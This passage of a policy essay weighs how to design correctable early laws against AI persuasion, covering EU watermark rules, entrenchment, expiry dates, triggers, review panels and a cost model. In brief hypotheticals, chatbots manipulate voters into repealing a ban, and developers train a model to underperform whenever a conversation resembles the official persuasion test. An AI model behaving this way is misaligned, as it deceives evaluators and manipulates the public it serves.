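No government has adopted such a rule for AI, but the United States tried a cruder version for mail. The Comstock Act of 1873 banned mailing obscene material and information about contraception. Its supporters believed it protected young people from corruption. In 1914 prosecutors used it to charge Margaret Sanger, who published a magazine advocating birth control, though they later dropped the case. A court weakened the ban in 1936, but Congress did not remove contraception from the Act until 1971, 98 years after passing it.

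The ban was hard to repeal partly because it restricted the discussion that might have persuaded people to repeal it. Opinion on contraception changed anyway, because people could talk to one another and many ignored the law. A filter that scanned every message would be harder to evade than the Post Office was. Freezing values is the most speculative mistake an early safeguard could make, but it comes closest to true lock-in.

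### Labels on AI text

The EU's labelling rules, which took effect in August 2026, may do too much in some ways and too little in others. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) describes their two main duties. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. People and organisations that publish deepfakes, or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must tell their audience that AI was used.

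Anthropic watermarks text. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and the company makes the model slightly more likely to choose some of them, following a secret pattern. The pattern can't be detected from one word, but someone with the key can detect it in a long enough passage.

Mike Masnick attacked the rules in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He thinks the EU hurried because it wrongly believed it had regulated social media too late, and that it aimed at a threat that never really materialised. He argues that people have correctly identified most fakes, while some people caught behaving badly on genuine video have claimed it was a deepfake. A watermark also shows only that someone used AI, not how they used it, so critics could accuse an honest writer of cheating. Masnick is particularly concerned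 about non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

The details support part of his complaint. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, found that Anthropic's watermark covers text that its model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Yet a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a label. Marking genuine material could also endanger people. Masnick later described a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker sends journalists secret footage of corporate wrongdoing, and her editing software embeds information that reveals who she is.

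WITNESS nevertheless supports the rules overall. Its *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* argues that society needs transparency standards now, to protect trust in real images and leave room for satire. Masnick's own example supports this argument, because a politician will find it harder to dismiss a real video as fake if people can check its origin. He also focuses on deepfakes, while the evidence is strongest for the threat of persuasion by text. A mark on text could help researchers expose a group of fake accounts, although single posts would usually be too short to test for it.

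The rules should be fairly easy to correct, but it may be harder to restore the reputation of a student whom a teacher has wrongly accused. According to WITNESS, the Commission has promised to review the code of practice, which explains how to comply, at least every two years. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that the EU has already postponed the marking duty for existing systems to December 2026.

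### When a weak rule looks like a solution

An early safeguard can also do harm by achieving too little. Santos and Castellanos (2026) ask in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* whether Europe is protecting the public or hiding serious risks behind superficial labels. Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was glad the law had passed but disappointed that the public had no effective detection tools. The code encourages but doesn't require marking for models that anyone can download. GovAI warns in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that labels could become useless if people ignore them or if most online content comes from AI.

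Labelling only some messages can even mislead people. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues reported that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Voters who get used to labels on AI messages might likewise assume that an unlabelled message came from a person.

Politicians may draw the same kind of conclusion and turn to other problems once they have passed a law. The evidence on this is mixed. California and New York each adopted fairly modest rules for companion chatbots in 2025, then passed much stronger protections for children in 2026. The first laws don't seem to have ended the demand for action, and they may have given legislators something to build on.

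Cigarette warnings are a less encouraging example. In 1964 American regulators planned to require warnings on packets and advertisements. The next year Congress passed a law that required only a mild warning on packets and barred regulators and states from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. Tobacco companies later used the warnings in court to argue that smokers had known the risks.

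The mild warning probably did less harm than the ban on stronger ones. A weak rule on AI persuasion would likewise do little harm if legislators could still add to it. But a federal law that required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and prohibited states from requiring anything more would be worse than no federal law, because it could override most of New York's and California's protections for children.

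## How to make early rules correctable

A mistaken safeguard does less harm if people can repeal it once they notice the mistake. However, making bad safeguards easy to repeal also makes good ones easy to repeal, and companies that dislike the good ones may later have superhuman persuaders to campaign for repeal.

### A vote for repeal

In 2027 a state assembly bans chatbots from cultivating a user's affection to change their political views. By 2037 most adults talk every day to AI systems that can out-argue any human, and 61 percent of voters choose to repeal the ban.

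Voters who turned against the ban may be right. Perhaps it made companies so nervous that they stopped companion chatbots from discussing politics at all, and housebound people lost their only partner for such conversations. Or perhaps the ban works well, and voters turned against it because their chatbots spent months describing it as an insult to them. An official could not tell from the result which had happened.

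The ban ends in both cases if it is an ordinary law, and survives in both if the assembly entrenched it by requiring 75 percent of the vote for repeal. But a superhuman persuader has a better chance of reaching 75 percent than a few thousand housebound people do, so entrenchment could block an honest correction and still let the strongest manipulation through.

Defenders of entrenchment often compare it to the story in the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, describes asking graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The crew at least know where the Sirens live and when the ship has passed them, but in 2037 nobody knows whether the voters are being manipulated. Those voters also have ten years'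 experience of the ban, which the assembly of 2027 lacked.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The social theorist Jon Elster popularized the Ulysses comparison in 1979 but later changed his mind about applying it to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also restricted his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

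The imagined ban fits Seip's remark quite well. Everyone under 28 in 2037 was too young to vote in 2027. The assembly's members probably didn't expect to fall for a chatbot themselves, and meant to restrain companies and protect more gullible people. To entrench the ban, they need a reason that the people it binds could accept.

*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out Waldron's objections to treating a constitution as self-binding, like Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him to the mast. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and will be out of his mind when he wants to cancel it, but voters at two dates usually differ only in which opinions are more common. It is unclear why the earlier majority should count as the public's real voice. Ulysses also gives his crew exact instructions, whereas a constitution gives judges abstract principles to interpret. And if the worry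 is a passing panic, a delay would be enough. Sweden's parliament, for example, can change the constitution by a simple majority, but it must pass the change twice, with a general election in between.

Waldron's point about majorities would fail if there were persuaders in the strong sense, since voters who would accept any claim really would be like Ulysses near the Sirens. His point mostly holds if there are only persuaders in the weak sense. The voters of 2037 would have heard more arguments than the assembly did, some of them misleading, but that has always been true of voters. In the weak case, delaying a second vote by a year also looks promising, because it might undo the effects of a sudden campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months after the contests between AI and expert humans, and most of AI's effect on their opinions had gone. The delay would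 help much less against an AI companion that voters talked to throughout that year.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg (2007) objects to entrenchment more broadly. In *Defending Democracy Against Entrenchment*, she argues that changing fundamental laws is an essential democratic activity and need not come from passion or weakness of will. In the cases she studied, from ancient Athens to postwar Germany, entrenchment often protected narrow interests and injustice. It can also encourage citizens to treat old rules as infallible. At best, she concludes, it moves change from legislatures to courts. A company that wanted to loosen the entrenched ban in 2037 might then have to persuade a handful of judges to reinterpret "affection", instead of persuading millions of voters.

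Entrenchment may not keep a rule stable. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that entrenched law can change only in small steps, so if voters' preferences keep moving in one direction, the law ends up as unstable as ordinary law and less popular. If people slowly came to regard companion chatbots as friends, an entrenched ban on them might lose one clause after another while most voters remained unhappy with it.

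Kis's reply to Waldron suggests a better use for entrenchment. A community can't decide anything until it has settled on a procedure, and some procedures are more likely than others to reach good decisions. So people have a reason to bind themselves to a better procedure even if nobody expects to become irrational. This is a reason to entrench the procedure the public uses to reconsider safeguards against manipulation, while leaving the safeguards themselves open to change.

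### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date ends on that date unless legislators renew it. A bad safeguard would then lapse without anyone having to win a campaign to repeal it, and critics of a flawed one could demand changes in return for voting to renew it.

For almost two decades, Congress has had to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act periodically to keep it in force. The law lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, and the agencies collect some Americans' messages in the process. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of legislators has pushed for stronger privacy protections at every renewal. In 2024 the Senate missed the deadline and the law briefly lapsed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

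Renewal went worse this year. In April Congress rejected extensions of five years and 18 months, then settled for ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). A second extension, of 45 days, followed (The Washington Times, 2026). A three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible until President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and it lapsed on 12 June. In mid-November Congress still hadn't decided whether to restore it through the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

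The deal collapsed over an appointment, although the law had some of the best-connected supporters in Washington. A ban on manipulative companions would have to rely on parents and researchers for support. A persuader trying to end the ban could convince half of its supporters that the text was too weak to be worth renewing and the other half that it was too strict. The ban could then lapse without a majority for repeal.

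A grace period would help legislators repair an accidental lapse. Surveillance continued after June because a special court had certified the programme for 12 months in March, and the law allows collection until the certification runs out. Legislators could similarly keep a safeguard in force for a year after its expiry date. But people may not know about the grace period, or may choose not to mention it, and a frightened legislature might then renew a flawed safeguard unchanged to avoid a gap. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants surveillance reform, accused officials and congressional leaders of exaggerating the danger of the April deadline to deprive Congress of its leverage.

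An assembly can also set an expiry date for a rule's entrenchment and leave the rule itself in place. Zurn notes that the American founders put three provisions beyond amendment, two of them for only twenty years. One of those two protected the international slave trade, which Congress banned from the first day it could. The third, which gives each state equal votes in the Senate unless it agrees to fewer, has no end date and still applies. An assembly could likewise make its chatbot ban hard to repeal until 2035 and keep it as an ordinary law afterwards. That would protect the ban from the first superhuman persuaders, but a company that expected to be in business in 2036 could wait until then to seek repeal.

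### Scheduled review

A scheduled review requires someone to re-examine a rule on a set date, and the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. A good safeguard therefore won't lapse because of a dispute over an appointment, but a bad one may stay in place for decades despite reviews.

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about whether Americans should rewrite their constitution every generation, a dispute the *Intergenerational Justice Review* revisited in its *Editorial* (2017). New York has a mild version of Jefferson's idea, under which the state must ask voters every twenty years whether to call a convention to revise its constitution. Voters rejected a convention in 1957, 1977, 1997 and 2017, the last time by more than four to one. They may have been content with the constitution they had, but unions and other groups that feared losing existing protections also campaigned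 hard against the 2017 proposal. It is easier to make an unknown change look risky than to show that a particular change would be good.

A persuader could exploit this to protect a bad safeguard. If the law let only certified chatbots discuss politics, the companies that run them would want to keep the law, and their chatbots would be the only ones allowed to discuss it with voters before each review.

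Small bodies can review a rule more often than an electorate can. The court that certifies Section 702 surveillance does so every year. But reviewers depend on the evidence they receive. To find out whether the chatbot ban was working, they would need records of conversations, which the AI companies hold. They would probably use AI to summarise millions of them. A company could choose records that made its product look good, or supply the software that wrote the summaries. Reviewers would be harder to mislead if they could run their own experiments and pay people to look for mistakes.

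The interval between reviews matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will probably squeeze a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and warns that institutions' usual trial and error would then be too slow. At that pace, a review every five years would be like one every fifty years today. Legislators can revise a rule between reviews, as the EU did when it amended its AI Act in 2026, so fixed review dates matter most for rules that nobody powerful wants to reopen.

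### Trigger clauses

With a trigger clause, the assembly might agree now to cap the length and speed of political chatbots' messages, starting when any public chatbot moves average opinion by more than 20 points in a standard experiment. If that never happens, the cap never takes effect, so a badly designed one does no harm.

Since 1970, the United States has let jobless people claim unemployment benefits for longer when their state's rate of insured unemployment reaches a numerical trigger. This rate counts only people claiming regular benefits. By the 1980s a smaller share of jobless people were claiming them, and Congress had also made the trigger stricter. Few states reached it in the recession of 1990 and 1991, so Congress had to pass an emergency programme, and in 1992 it let states add a trigger based on total unemployment.

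A persuasion trigger could fail in the same way. The standard experiment might measure one 15-minute conversation and miss a dangerous AI companion that changes people's views over two years. Developers would also have a reason to cheat, and could train a chatbot to argue less well whenever a conversation resembled the official test. A superhuman persuader might convince the officials in charge that the test was faulty. The assembly could reduce these problems by applying the cap to every new model until its developer showed that the model was below the threshold.

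Triggers work better when nobody can dispute whether the event has happened. Thirteen American states had passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion. When the Court did so in June 2022, some of the bans took effect the same day, though judges blocked others. South Dakota had passed its ban in 2005, so many of the people it affected had never had a chance to vote for or against the legislators who wrote it. A persuasion trigger that stayed dormant for 17 years would raise the same complaint.

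People also can't learn how a rule works in practice until it takes effect. If the cap were in force now, officials could find out whether it frustrated voters who wanted a full explanation of a ballot measure, and adjust it. Otherwise, people will discover its faults only when superhuman persuaders appear, which is when they are least able to trust their own complaints. Trying the cap in a few local elections beforehand would reveal some of those faults earlier.

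### Protecting the procedure and leaving the rule open

In the most promising design, the assembly would entrench only the procedure for changing its ban, so an ordinary majority could still change the ban's content. Before any repeal vote, the state might choose 200 citizens by lot and pay them to stop using persuasive AI systems for six months. They would then hear human advocates for both sides and publish a recommendation, and the public would vote.

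The Catholic Church has used some form of such isolation to elect popes since the thirteenth century, originally to make cardinals decide faster and later also to limit outside pressure. In May 2025, 133 cardinals gave up their phones and had no contact with the outside world until they elected Pope Leo XIV two days later. This shows that a small group can deliberate in isolation and that a very large public can accept the result. But cardinals bring their opinions with them. Two days without a chatbot would hardly affect views that someone had formed over ten years of talking to one, so the citizens would need months.

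Even six months might be too short, and the people willing to give up their AI systems for that long would probably be the ones who liked them least. The panel could then lean towards keeping the ban, and it would know less than other people about living with these systems. To deal with this, the state could recruit 400 volunteers who were all willing to stop using AI, randomly choose half to do so, and give both halves the same hearings. If both halves favoured repeal, the ban would probably be a mistake. If only the half that still used AI favoured it, officials would have reason to suspect manipulation, though that half might also have learned something true and important from AI.

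A persuader's best move would be to attack the procedure before attacking the ban. In ancient Athens, citizens could prosecute anyone who proposed an illegal decree. In 411 BC, during the war with Sparta, conspirators wanted to replace the democracy. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), recounts that they gathered the assembly at a temple more than a mile outside the city. At first they moved only to let any Athenian propose anything without punishment, with heavy penalties for anyone who prosecuted the proposer. Once the motion had passed, they abolished all the offices and handed power to a council of four hundred. An account attributed to Aristotle often contradicts Thucydides, but Livius' *Aristotle on the Oligarchic Coup* shows that in this account, too, the conspirators began by lifting the ban on illegal proposals.

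The conspirators had already murdered some of their opponents, so persuasion was not their only tool, but a campaign in 2037 could still follow the same order of events. Voters who would never repeal a ban on manipulation might agree to abolish a slow, expensive panel of 200 strangers, and the ban would then be easy to repeal. The obvious defence is to require any change to the procedure to go through the procedure itself.

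An ordinary law may not be able to do this, because of the American constitutional principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) discusses this principle and argues for abandoning it. The assembly would probably have to amend the state's constitution. California has an easier route, because its legislature generally can't repeal a law that voters passed as a ballot initiative without their approval.

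*Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (Schwartzberg, 2004) describes how the Athenians took pride in being able to change their laws but also used clauses to make some of them immutable. After the disasters at the end of the fifth century BC, they made changing the law more complicated but continued to do it. Entrenching a procedure is closer to that reform than to an immutable law, though Schwartzberg's warning about infallible rules applies to procedures too. If the panel proved corrupt or useless, the public would need the panel's help to get rid of it. An expiry date on the entrenchment would limit that danger.

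### What waiting and acting might cost

The case for acting early depends partly on how likely people are to correct a wrong rule, as a simple model shows. If a state waits, let *p* be the chance that it loses the opportunity to adopt safeguards, and *L* the loss if that happens. The expected loss from waiting is *pL*. If the state acts now, let *q* be the chance that its rule is wrong, *r* the chance that people correct a wrong rule, and *M* the loss if the wrong rule stays, including any protection it fails to give. The expected loss from acting is *q*(1 − *r*)*M*.

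For illustration, put the loss from a closed window at 100 and its chance at 0.3, so that waiting costs 30. Suppose the early rule has a 0.6 chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule that stays costs 60. The cost of acting then depends on *r*:

| Chance of correcting a wrong rule | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.35 (correction is possible only while the window is open) | 23.4 | 30 |
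| 0.1 | 32.4 | 30 |

If the chance of correction, *r*, is 0.5, acting is clearly better than waiting, even though the rule is more likely to be wrong than right. The two are equally good when *r* is one in six, and waiting is better when *r* is only 0.1. But a public that can no longer deliberate freely may be unable to correct anything. If correction is impossible once the window closes, the 0.5 applies only in the 70 percent of cases where the window stays open, which lowers the overall chance to 0.35.

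A closing window is therefore a reason to act early, but it also makes mistakes less likely to be fixed later. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected harm from waiting rises from 30 to 50, and the expected harm from acting rises from 23.4 to 27 because a wrong rule is more likely to stay. Acting early is still better with these numbers, but an advocate who says that the window is closing fast can't also assure people that a bad rule will be easy to repeal in ten years. And if the harm from a wrong rule that stayed were more than about 167, waiting would be better even if the window were certain to close.

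The model assumes that a later rule is right, which favors waiting, and that a corrected error does no harm, which favors acting early. These assumptions may roughly cancel out. If each corrected error did 10 units of harm before its repeal, the expected loss from acting early would rise by 3 units in the first row. If a later rule had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, with the same loss as a wrong early rule and an even chance of correction, the expected loss from waiting would rise by about 4 units.

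Leaving out the 2037 vote matters more. The early rule has a 0.4 chance of being right, and there is a 0.3 chance that the window closes. If persuaders had an even chance of getting a good rule repealed after the window closed, the expected loss from acting would rise by 6, from the 23.4 in the second row to 29.4, and the advantage over waiting would almost disappear. Making a safeguard easy to repeal raises both the chance of correcting a bad rule and the risk of losing a good one. The entrenched procedure is promising because it might make correction more likely without adding to that risk, if a panel can tell a bad rule from a good one that people have been talked out of.

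The answer also depends on the safeguard. Requiring chatbots to disclose who pays for them might prevent only a fifth of the loss, so the expected harm from waiting would be 6. But a mistake would do little harm. If *M* were 10, the expected harm from acting would be 5.4 even with only a 0.1 chance of correction. A law that made everyone use the same certified filter might prevent the whole loss, but a mistake could do 200 units of harm. At the middle value of *r*, the expected harm would then be 78 from acting and 30 from waiting. The true value of *r* would probably be lower because the filter could block criticism of it.
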